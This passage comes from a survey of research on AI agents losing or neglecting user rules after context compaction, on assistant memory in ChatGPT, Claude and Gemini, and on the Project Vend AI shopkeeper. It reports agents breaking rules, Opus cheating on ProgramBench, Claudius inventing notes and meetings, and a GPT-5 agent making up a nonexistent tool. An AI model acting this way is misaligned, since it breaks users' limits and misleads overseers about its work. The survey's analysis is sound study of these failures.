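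Excluding responses that the judge found unclear, the agent complied 73 per cent of the time when it had the complete history, 32 per cent after compaction, and 28 per cent when it had never received the instruction. It almost always complied when the instruction came right after the summary. For the same six instructions, the gap between the complete history and the summary was 17 percentage points with multiple-choice questions and 42 points with free responses. The multiple-choice results may therefore understate how much compaction changes an agent's behaviour.

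## Which rules survive when working agents summarize their history

The inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues had no comparison group that kept working without compaction. Chen (2026) made this comparison with seven models in *Governance Decay*.

The test suite, ConstraintRot, has nine tasks. In each, the agent first receives a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. After a long series of harmless requests, the user asks for something the rule forbids. The agent has everything it needs to carry out the request and answers with a single tool call. A program checks that call, for instance by reading the recipient's address, so nobody has to judge whether the agent broke the rule.

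The table shows how often it did, in per cent.

| Model | Never had the rule | Rule in the full history | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

The main run had 1,323 episodes across seven conditions, so each model's figure is based on only 27. DeepSeek and Kimi broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never been given the rule. Chen suggests that the summary makes the forbidden task look like ordinary pending work, but DeepSeek's difference, 16 violations against 10, could be chance. The overall increase in violations is much better supported. A second run, with five of the models and twice as many repetitions, put it at 37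 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 31 to 43.

### Tracing the violations to the summary

A language model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. The agent never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, but broke it in 38 per cent of the 315 episodes where the summary left it out. An agent whose summary omits a rule therefore behaves much like one that never had the rule.

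These counts combine ordinary compaction with two conditions in which Chen altered the history to make the rule harder to keep. A recount of 81 compaction episodes by majority vote of three judges gave almost the same result. There were no violations in the 18 episodes where the rule survived, and there were violations in 40 per cent of the other 63. The judges agreed only 62 to 83 per cent of the time, and one of them marked every rule as lost. But random errors of this kind would make the two groups look more alike, so they are unlikely to have produced the difference.

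Summaries that keep the rule might also differ from the others in some other way, so Chen isolated the rule's effect by editing the summaries for GLM-5.1. GLM broke the rule in 60 per cent of episodes when the summary left it out, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule when it had the long history uncompressed. That history was only about 5,900 tokens long, though, so the test doesn't show that a model would still follow the rule after 100,000 tokens.

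In another experiment, each of three models wrote summaries that all three then acted on. Each cell again gives the percentage of its 15 episodes that had a violation.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM did well with its own summaries and badly with the others, so its good result in the first table came mostly from the way it summarizes. The agent also matters, because DeepSeek broke the rule nearly three times as often as Claude when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Chen therefore goes too far in concluding that only the summarizer causes the failure.

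### Which rules are most at risk

Five of the nine rules are specific to an organization. They limit email to company addresses, purchases to $100, deployments to one region and messages to English, and they forbid sending status reports by email. The other four forbid things that models tend to refuse anyway: deleting a production database, reading a private access key, disclosing a customer's social security number and disabling security logs. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for the organization-specific rules and by 6 points for the other four.

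Models learn in training to refuse acts like those in the second group, so they mostly still refuse when the written rule disappears. A safety test that covered only such acts would make compaction look almost harmless. Yue's instruction to wait before deleting belongs in the first group.

Where a rule appears in the agent's input also matters. Developers can put instructions in a system message, which the software often leaves intact when it compacts the conversation. When Chen put the organization's rules there, compaction caused no additional violations. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the user had stated the rule in conversation, 45 when the rule came from a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool's output.

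Violations also depended on how the history was shortened. Agents broke the rule in 38 per cent of episodes when the oldest text was dropped, in 26 per cent with ordinary summaries, and in none when the beginning and end were kept. The last method worked because the rule came at the beginning, and it would not protect a rule given in the middle of a session.

All these rates depend on the length limit for the summary, which Chen deliberately made tight. Reducing the limit from 300 words to 15 cut the share of rules that survived from 88 to 23 per cent and raised violations from 7 to 28 per cent. For one compaction with a summary of normal length, 7 per cent may therefore be a better guide than 30. Long sessions involve more than one compaction, however, and the violation rate reached 78 per cent after four. In small tests with an existing summarizer from LangMem, a library for agent memory,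 DeepSeek broke the rule in 95 per cent of 20 episodes and GLM in 70 per cent.

### Steady scores and missing rules

ConstraintRot's sessions are short and artificial. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents on tasks that can take hours: reproducing a machine-learning paper (PaperBench), rebuilding a program from its documentation and a copy the agent can run but not read (ProgramBench), and training a small language model (PostTrainBench). They ran several models in the same open-source agent software and triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At 160,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times.

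The scores of Opus and GPT-5.4 hardly depended on the setting, although the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion. The PaperBench score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest setting. No other compaction method did better than an ordinary summary, even when the agent also had a file of its complete earlier history.

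ProgramBench has three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write an original implementation. The rules appear only in the first user message, so after compaction the agent has them only if its summary restates them. The summarization prompt includes a request for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary omitted 0.92 rules out of three, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The model writes each new summary from a context that starts with the previous one, so it can't recover a rule that has been dropped.

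Part of this increase probably reflects which runs lasted long enough to be counted. Opus omitted only 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. It also compacted much less often, so the later averages come mostly from the two GPT models. The counts seem reliable. A person checked 110 summaries without seeing the judging model's verdicts, and in most disagreements the judging model had counted a rule as present and the person had counted it as missing.

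An agent can lose its rules without its score falling because it can recover most of what a summary leaves out. It can reread its code, notes and test results on disk, but the rules are not stored there. The score counts how many tests the finished program passes, and a copied program can also pass them.

Other evaluations of compaction also focus on task performance. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes histories from successful runs, compacts them partway through and measures whether the agent can still finish. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that leading models lose little or no accuracy when they compact often. An agent could do well on either measure after losing every rule it didn't need to finish the task.

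Salle and colleagues rescored the ProgramBench and PostTrainBench runs, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The new score was 0.03 below the task average in runs without compaction and 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more compactions. The ordinary score didn't show this decline, staying within 0.07 of the same average however often the agent had compacted its history. The results don't prove that compaction caused the violations, which were few, because longer runs also give an agent more time to break a rule.

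### Instructions from real users

Salle and colleagues examined 44 sessions with at least one compaction from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents. They had a language model extract 269 instructions that still applied, then checked each against the next summary. The summaries lost 19 per cent of the instructions.

Summaries dropped specifications of what to build only 6.2 per cent of the time. They dropped instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, 35.9 per cent of the time, and limits on what the agent could change 36.8 per cent of the time. This is probably because a model's summary mainly keeps what the model needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the instruction to pause.

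Only 39 instructions were about how to work, and the summaries lost 14 of them, so the exact rates are uncertain. A second judge, from another company's model family, put the overall loss at 24.5 per cent and agreed with the first on 89 per cent of instructions. It also found that the summaries lost specifications least often and the other two groups much more often.

Agents don't always violate an instruction they have lost. Salle and colleagues checked each ProgramBench rule after each compaction, excluding runs in which the agent had broken a rule before the first compaction. Agents broke a rule missing from the summary in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6 per cent) and a retained rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3 per cent). In SWE-chat, among instructions that became relevant again, they broke 7 of 24 missing ones (29 per cent) and 26 of 137 retained ones (19 per cent). Agents broke missing rules more often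 in both comparisons, as expected, but either difference could be due to chance. Compaction also can't explain most of the cheating by Opus on ProgramBench, because in 10 of the 12 runs where Opus broke a rule, it had already done so before any compaction.

These results are compatible with Chen's much higher rates. Every ConstraintRot episode ends with a request that the rule forbids, whereas an agent rebuilding a program can compact its history many times without any reason to go online. In SWE-chat, half the missing instructions never came up again. The 30 per cent in ConstraintRot is the risk when someone asks for a forbidden action. To estimate their own risk, users would also need to know how often that happens.

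### Rules that are still there

In SWE-chat, agents broke 26 retained instructions. These are cases of neglect, in which an agent fails to act on a rule that is still in its context. Like forgetting, neglect gets worse over a session, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 50-turn conversations, with instructions such as a limit on answer length. When the user gave one instruction at the start, accuracy fell by 26 per cent on average between the first turn and the last. Some of that drop may have happened because conversations that outgrew a model's context window lost their oldest turns. But in another version, the user had given every current instruction within the previous 15 turns, and accuracy still fell by 27 per cent on average and by 9 per cent for the best model.

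Agents may be especially prone to neglect prohibitions. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had agents read a list of formatting rules and then investigate a technical fault. Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73 per cent at the fifth turn to 33 per cent at the sixteenth, but the model still included a required incident number in every response. Two other models showed a similar pattern, and a fourth, Gemma 4 31B, hardly ever broke a rule. The two rules possibly fared differently because each response with the incident number gives the model a recent example to copy, while a response without bullet points shows no sign of the ban. These rules concerned style, and models might follow a ban on something dangerous more consistently.

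Models can neglect even a trivial requirement. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told the coding agent Claude Code to start every function with a particular comment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 60 to 68 per cent of functions in the main tests, although it never wrote the comment without the instruction. Neither the length of the instruction file nor the instruction's position in it made a detectable difference. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6 per cent with each additional function, but McMillan noticed this trend only while analyzing the data, and it was absent from one of the three longer tasks.

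Researchers disagree about what causes the decline. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) attributes it to input length. The five models it tested did between 13.9 and 85 per cent worse on longer inputs, even when they could retrieve all the relevant information. In *LEAPS* (2026), recall stayed fairly steady as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but the models got worse at keeping track of a changing situation. A model may therefore repeat a rule correctly and still fail to apply it.

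*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) attributes the decline in task success to the number of dependent steps. Padding the context with extra text didn't make success fall faster as tasks grew longer, but compressing the context did. If the same holds for following rules, shortening the history would not stop agents from neglecting the rules still in their context, and might also cause them to lose some rules.

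A reminder can't show whether an agent has lost a rule or merely neglected it, because it helps in both cases, although it did distinguish the forgetful Odysseus from the impatient one. In the conversations Canaverde and colleagues studied, accuracy returned to its initial level whenever the user replaced an old instruction with a new one.

### Putting the rule back

Chen's remedy for loss, like the list that Wang and colleagues tested, keeps the rules separate from the summary. After every compaction, the software reinserts each rule word for word and checks that it is present. This reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction. It also didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99 per cent of 84 permitted requests, such as emails to colleagues, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was only in the full history.

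The method protects only rules that someone has stated in a form the software can quote, not expectations the user never put into words. The perfect result also depends on the models never breaking these rules while the rules were in context, unlike the agent in the inbox experiment.

To keep an agent from neglecting a rule, the software has to repeat it during the session as well as after compaction. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that instructions consistently lost influence in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. The software it describes adds a short reminder when it detects signs of trouble, such as an agent about to stop too early. Agents obeyed these reminders more often when the software sent them as user messages than as system messages. A developer may therefore need to put a rule in the system message, where it will survive compaction, and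 repeat it in the conversation, where the agent is more likely to act on it.

Repeating some prohibitions to an agent barely improves compliance. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on the rules that open-source projects set for work done with AI. Unprompted, the agents opened the file containing the relevant policy in only 12 of 347 runs. Quoting the rule made three of the four more likely to disclose that they had used AI, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed it 77 per cent of the time. But when the rule required them to refuse the work, three agents never refused, even with the prohibition quoted word for word, and the fourth refused 10 per cent of the time.

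## Memory across sessions in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have to carry information between conversations that may be months apart, and some of it goes out of date in between. Suppose a user tells her assistant in March that she is vegetarian. In June she starts eating fish but still avoids meat, and in October she asks for a restaurant recommendation. The assistant may have no record of her diet, only the record from March, or two conflicting records.

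### What each assistant keeps

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the model added to the list only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The entries also tended to go stale. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that writes memories from past chats. In June 2026 it began releasing a new version that keeps revising a broader summary of the user. After the trip, for example, the new version should change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

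According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026 ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response, but OpenAI doesn't explain how ChatGPT judges that. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and a list of sources may appear below a response. OpenAI warns that both can be incomplete, so ChatGPT may still remember a user's diet even if the summary doesn't mention it.

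At first, Claude searched old chats only when a user asked. Anthropic said then that it would not build a profile of the user, according to BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*. In 2025 Anthropic introduced a single memory summary that Claude updated every 24 hours and users could edit. By the end of August 2026 it had moved most users to another design, described in its *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude now saves separate topics during a conversation, either on its own or when the user asks. Users can open, edit or delete any topic in the settings. Memory is on by default for individual plans and off for Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude loads every topic into a new conversation or only some.

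Gemini's paid version gained the ability to draw on past chats in February 2025 (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*). That August, Google introduced a setting that lets Gemini use past chats by default (9to5Google, 2025). Google renamed the feature "memory" in *Make the switch*. Users can also save facts and instructions themselves, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes," an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

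Gemini can also learn about users from other Google products. In March 2026, Google offered adult subscribers in the US a feature called Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini use their email, photos, searches and YouTube history. Gemini might then infer a user's diet from a restaurant receipt, for example. Google promises only that Gemini will try to show which of this information it used.

### One fact in four steps

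Assistants like these extract facts from conversations, consolidate them into a store, retrieve some later and delete some. If a user starts eating fish, for example, each step can go wrong in several ways.

| Step | Omission | Stale belief | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | She mentions her diet in passing, and the software doesn't save it | In June she only asks how to cook salmon, and the software saves nothing new | The software saves "vegetarian" and later "eats fish" |
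| Consolidation | A summary of her tastes leaves out her diet | The software keeps "vegetarian" because she said it more often | The summary calls her a vegetarian who loves salmon |
| Retrieval | A search for "restaurant" finds her budget but not her diet | The search finds only the March entry | The search finds both entries without dates |
| Deletion | She deletes the only record | She deletes the June chat, and the March entry remains | She deletes one of two conflicting entries, but an old chat still contains it |

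People are probably more likely to say that they are vegetarian than to say that they have started eating fish. A request for a salmon recipe is weak evidence of a new diet, because the salmon could be for a guest. Software that saves only explicit statements would miss a change the user never mentioned, while software that infers a diet from every request could record a change that never happened.

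The correct entry in October is "vegetarian until June 2026, now eats fish but not meat", which is longer than either of the originals. If the software shortens this to "eats fish", the assistant might recommend a steakhouse. OpenAI's Singapore example is easier because a trip, unlike a diet, has an end date, after which the software can revise the entry without hearing from the user. None of the three companies explains in its user help how its assistant chooses between conflicting memories.

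Retrieving both entries may be the least harmful of these errors, since the assistant could notice the conflict and ask which is right. If it retrieves only the stale entry, it has no reason to ask. The user may not notice the mistake either. ChatGPT can use dietary preferences to refine a web search for restaurants, and if it searches for vegetarian restaurants without mentioning why, she will see plausible suggestions and never learn that it left out the fish restaurants.

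Deleting a fact is complicated because the software may have several copies of it.

| Assistant | If the user deletes only the chat | How to remove the fact |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A separate saved memory can remain | Delete the saved memory, the chat and any copies in the summary, files or connected apps |
| Claude, current design | The saved topic remains | Delete the topic, and the chat if Claude can search it |
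| Claude, older design | The memory changes within 24 hours | Delete the chat |
| Gemini, as of March 2026 | Gemini may find the fact in another chat or a connected app | Delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app |

The older Claude design, which some Enterprise customers still use, looks better for privacy, but it could undo a correction. If the user deleted the June chat for an unrelated reason, "vegetarian" might be the only evidence of her diet left at the next update. In the current design, a corrected topic would survive. ChatGPT can recreate a memory that its user thought was gone, because turning Memory off doesn't delete old chats, and ChatGPT may learn from them when she turns it back on.

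Moving to another assistant adds another round of extraction and consolidation. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* tells users to paste a prompt into their old assistant and copy its answer into Gemini. If the answer includes "vegetarian" without a date, Gemini would receive a fact from March as though it were new.

### Developers' tools for long tasks

Developers who build agents on these models choose their own memory tools. A memory file could preserve a detail that a compaction summary might omit, such as a user's diet. Clearing old tool results does not remove the user's messages.

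*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, agents solved as many problems when placeholders replaced old tool output as when a model summarized the history, and at lower cost. Shah and Kathrotia take this as a sign that agents lose constraints because software rewrites text, not because it shortens it. But SWE-bench Verified measures whether an agent repaired the software, and an agent can do that without following the user's rules. In Chen's tests of compaction, agents broke rules more often when the software dropped the oldest text than when it wrote a summary. Placeholders are safer mainly because tool output seldom contains the user's rules.

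Rules in agents' instruction files are often only advisory, because the software doesn't enforce them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which 84 to 96 per cent of the security rules in these files had no matching control in the software.

### How a memory loses its limits

A memory can record a claim accurately and still mislead an assistant if it leaves out who made the claim. Suppose a user's brother writes in an email that she is vegan. An entry reading "her brother thinks she is vegan" would be harmless, but "the user is vegan" might lead the assistant to change her dinner order. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority collapse, in which a memory keeps a claim but drops the limits on how the assistant may use it.

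The study uses 350 pairs of conversations built from 50 customer-service histories. In one version of each pair, the user states a fact or instruction directly. In the other, the same content comes from another source, such as a tool, an outside document or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. A language model then turns each conversation into at most 16 memories. A later task calls for an action that the user's own statement would justify but the other source's would not.

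Zhan and colleagues found authority collapse in 48 of 49 combinations of seven models and seven sets of memory-writing instructions. Shah and Kathrotia describe these as combinations of memory systems and models, which is slightly misleading. Zhan and colleagues adapted five of the instruction sets from the widely used agent-memory systems Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta, and ran all seven sets through the same interface. They did not test those systems themselves, or the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

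A combination counts among the 48 if it failed even once in 350 cases, so the failure rates, which varied widely, are more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned 2.6 per cent of the unauthorized claims into memories with too much authority when it followed one set of Mem0 instructions, and 44.3 per cent when it followed Letta's. The average across the 49 combinations was 17.8 per cent. The models left out 74.0 per cent of the claims and kept 8.2 per cent with their limits intact, so about two thirds of the claims they recorded lost their limits.

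GPT-5.5 with the same Mem0 instructions was the exception among the 49. It recorded none of the unauthorized claims, so it could not misrepresent them.

The memories also omitted things users had said themselves, keeping on average only 61.5 per cent of the direct user statements that the later task required. When Zhan and colleagues marked the important passage, models kept 98.2 per cent of the users' statements, but they also gave too much authority to 55.8 per cent of the unauthorized claims. Adding an instruction to preserve the source reduced that figure to 9.9 per cent, and the models still kept almost all the users' statements.

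In a separate test, Zhan and colleagues gave seven models ready-made memories, each containing the claim, and let the models act on them. The table shows how often the models took the specified action when the source did not permit it and when it did.

| What the model received | Forbidden action taken | Permitted action taken |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
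| The claim with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with both | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| The claim with a general warning about unreliable memories | 26.2% | 26.1% |

The first row is unsurprising, because the memory has the same content in both cases and the model cannot tell them apart. The second is more worrying, because a model that could read where the claim came from still took the forbidden action four times in ten. An explicit label had a much larger effect, while a general warning made models less willing to act on any memory, including good ones.

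In a complete pipeline, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and acted on them, and Qwen3.7-Max predicted the labels. Forbidden actions fell from 59 to 0 in 350 cases, and permitted actions rose from 139 to 140. However, Zhan and colleagues had used some of these cases to choose the models. In the 70 cases they held back, forbidden actions fell from 10 to 0, which is compatible with a true rate of a few per cent. Labels also can't restore a missing fact, and the pipeline failed to record 94 of the 350 statements users made themselves.

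### When an old memory is worse than none

Whether an assistant should rely on a claim can also change over time. The user's statement that she was vegetarian was a good reason to avoid fish restaurants in March but not in October. An append-only store, which adds new entries and never removes old ones, still returns the old statement to the assistant.

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents perform after such a reversal. In their main simulation, an agent must choose the right tool for each task, and the correct choice changes without warning. A second version runs real programs on files, and a third simulates a user whose preferences change. Their memory system, also called TEPA, stops retrieving an entry when newer evidence contradicts it. The table gives success rates after a full reversal, in per cent.

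| Test | No memory | Append-only | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | 30.9 | 21.0 | 95.0 |
| Programs run on real files | 29.8 | 20.3 | 95.0 |
| Changed preferences | 83.7 | 13.8 | 87.2 |

In all three tests, the agent with an append-only memory did worse than an agent with no memory. Zhou and colleagues explain the result with a simple condition. Let ξ be the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated entry, η the probability that it then follows it, and *b* the benefit of the memories that are still correct. Memory makes the agent worse off if:

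ξη > b

Suppose an assistant retrieves a user's old diet for 80 per cent of her restaurant requests and follows it half of those times. It then makes an avoidable mistake in 40 per cent of requests. If its correct memories, such as her address and budget, raise its success rate by only 30 percentage points, she would be better off with an assistant that remembered nothing.

These three tests used fixed decision rules, not language models. A language model that saw both entries with their dates might work out which was newer, so the figures don't predict how often ChatGPT would fail. The preference test also gives little evidence that having a memory helps. Over all its phases, the version of TEPA that Zhou and colleagues used performed within about one percentage point of an agent without memory.

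TEPA files each entry under a key, such as "diet", and counts how often later results confirm or contradict it. With *s* confirmations and *f* contradictions, the entry's score is:

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The software revokes the entry if its score falls below 0.3 after at least five results. An old habit with 20 confirmations would need 49 contradictions to fail this test, so a second rule looks only at recent results. If there are at least three and fewer than 34 per cent of them support the entry, the software revokes it. The software keeps revoked entries in an archive, where they no longer influence the agent but can become active again.

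Overwriting the old value did no better than the append-only store in the two tool tests. The software recorded a new value only after the agent had succeeded with it, and an agent that kept using the old value rarely found the new one. An assistant that recommends only vegetarian restaurants could get stuck in the same way, because it would have few chances to learn that the user enjoys fish.

Overwriting works well when the new fact arrives as a direct statement. Zhou and colleagues also used MemoryAgentBench, an outside benchmark in which later facts replace earlier ones, with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering the questions. In a short version with questions about single facts, TEPA and simple overwriting both scored 89.0 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for the append-only store. They did not test an empty memory for comparison, so the claim that old memories can be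 worse than none rests on the other tests.

TEPA did much worse on harder versions of the benchmark. Its score fell to 68.0 per cent with a longer history and to zero with a very long one. When the answer required several facts, it scored only 4.0 per cent, even with a short history. For example, to answer "What can I cook for my sister's husband?", the assistant has to know who the husband is and what he eats, and either could have changed.

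TEPA also depends on filing related facts under the same key. Zhou and colleagues generated the keys by fixed rules, which works when each entry states a value for a known category. A request for a salmon recipe doesn't obviously belong under "diet". If the software filed it under "recipes", it would not detect a conflict with an entry under "diet".

The main figures for a deployed assistant come from OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, success in following preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent, and long-term accuracy from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent. For preferences, OpenAI gives the example of checking whether ChatGPT suggests vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. These are large improvements, but ChatGPT still failed to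 follow preferences more than a quarter of the time.

An assistant should also recognize when it has nothing stored, but these experiments hardly test this. When Zhan and colleagues gave their agents no memory, the agents never took the specified action because they couldn't know the required detail. The scoring counted asking the user and inventing an answer as the same failure, even though a user looking for a restaurant is much better served by an assistant that asks about dietary restrictions than by one that assumes there are none.

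### Forgetting on request

Users often have good reasons to want an assistant to forget. Popular Science warns that someone could get into a ChatGPT account and read its memories, or that OpenAI's databases could leak. Old information can also be a nuisance. Syracuse University gives the example of a person who once asked Claude for help with catering and doesn't want to hear about sandwich platters in every later chat. Both ChatGPT and Claude offer temporary chats that add nothing to memory.

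Forgetting, even when crude, can also correct mistakes. After the reversal in Zhou and colleagues' main simulation, an agent that cleared its whole memory when it detected failures succeeded 79.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.0 per cent for one that kept everything.

Correction and privacy call for different kinds of deletion. When a user corrects a stored fact, such as their diet, keeping the old value in an archive, as TEPA does, helps the assistant make sense of earlier conversations and restore the value if the user returns to the old diet. A user who deletes a fact for privacy doesn't want it archived, but OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

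Some traces are harder to remove than a log. Shah and Kathrotia describe tests of open-weight models in which the software discarded part of a conversation but kept the model's cache, which stores intermediate calculations so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. In 25 of 63 cases, the discarded part still changed a decision, although it was no longer in the text sent to the model. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Information absorbed in training is even harder to remove, because it is spread across the model's parameters. Kumari (2026) explains in *AI amnesia* that carefully designed prompts can sometimes recover what a model appeared to have forgotten.

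Deleting information can also make an assistant break a commitment. OpenAI gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of a preference. ChatGPT can follow that instruction only if it remembers at least Stan's name. If the user deletes everything about him, including the instruction, ChatGPT might mention him the next time it finds his name in her email. OpenAI's "Don't mention this again" option avoids this problem by reducing references to the information without deleting its source, so it does little for the user's privacy.

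Claude's privacy settings could cause a more serious loss. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health, so a nut allergy might be missing from its memory when the user asks for a restaurant recommendation. The first time Claude declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice, and the user can then allow it to save such topics. If the user later turns this setting off, Claude removes its sensitive memories. On a company plan, the organization's owner can also delete every member's memories by turning memory off.

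A background process that updates memories has to distinguish facts that expire from instructions that don't. "I'm in Singapore" should lapse within weeks, while "never book a table without asking me" should last until the user withdraws it, even if it goes unused for a year. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises users to put anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind in saved memories, because ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail of past chats. An instruction saved there is less likely to disappear, but the user has to remember to remove it when she changes her mind.

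An assistant could sometimes delete private content but keep a reminder to ask the user. For example, after deleting a note about a user's allergy, it might keep "check for dietary restrictions before booking". The reminder doesn't identify the allergy, but anyone who read it could guess that the user had once mentioned a restriction.

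## Promises made by an AI shopkeeper

An agent that sells things receives instructions from users, but it also makes its own commitments, such as a price, a delivery date or a refund, and customers may rely on them weeks later. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it made such commitments to real people.

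### The shop and its notes

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The shopkeeper was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

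The shop's full history would not fit in the context window, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes on things such as its balance and expected cash flow. It had no dedicated system for tracking its dealings with customers, and Anthropic concluded that one would probably have helped.

Some of Claudius's notes were false. On March 31, it invented a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon employee. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After it realized that it was April Fool's Day, it recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. A false note can make an agent rule out what is actually true.

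### A discount policy that lasted days

Employees talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, and it let other customers use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic staff when they made up "99%" of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

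Anthropic does not explain the reversal. Claudius may have forgotten the plan. ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* reports that Andon's deployments use sliding windows, which drop older text, so Claudius could have lost the announcement unless it had saved it. A customer may instead have persuaded Claudius again to give a discount, or Claudius may have remembered the plan but decided, one customer at a time, that a discount was worth giving.

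Anthropic calls learning and memory "substantial challenges" in this phase but doesn't connect them with the discount codes. It suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made Claudius too willing to grant requests for discounts. Only the text in Claudius's context window when it issued the next code could settle whether memory problems also contributed.

Several of Claudius's other mistakes look like poor judgment. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the employee refrigerator next to it had the drink for free.

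### The one-dollar Cybertruck

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines at several companies. The examples are anonymized, so they may not all involve Claudius. In one, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" when everything, including special orders, cost $1, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold a customer called Ben $50,000 in store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit, which would have left him with $49,000 in credit for nothing.

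Forgetting doesn't explain these promises, because the agent had all the figures when Ben persuaded it to accept a terrible deal. It restated his terms and did the multiplication in its own message before asking whether to create the order.

The agent broke its promises only after someone asked whether the Happy Hour made financial sense. It then calculated that the goods would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40, asked Andon for guidance and eventually canceled orders. In its message to Andon, it still counted Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection", although it had let him pay with credit. It may have forgotten that part of the deal, or never understood it.

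Andon Labs also found that its agents often gave discounts after being explicitly told not to, and it attributes this to their eagerness to please. Reminding an agent of its profit goal helped, but that doesn't show the agent had forgotten the goal, as with the neglected rules in coding sessions.

Andon says agents can give customers false information about special orders because the correct information no longer fits in the context window or because they fail to check their claims with a tool. It doesn't say how often each happens, and warns that deception is hard to tell from forgetfulness. In one clearer case, an agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, and when questioned it made up a name and a list of inputs for it. The tool had never existed, so the agent couldn't have forgotten the facts about it.

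### New records and a new boss

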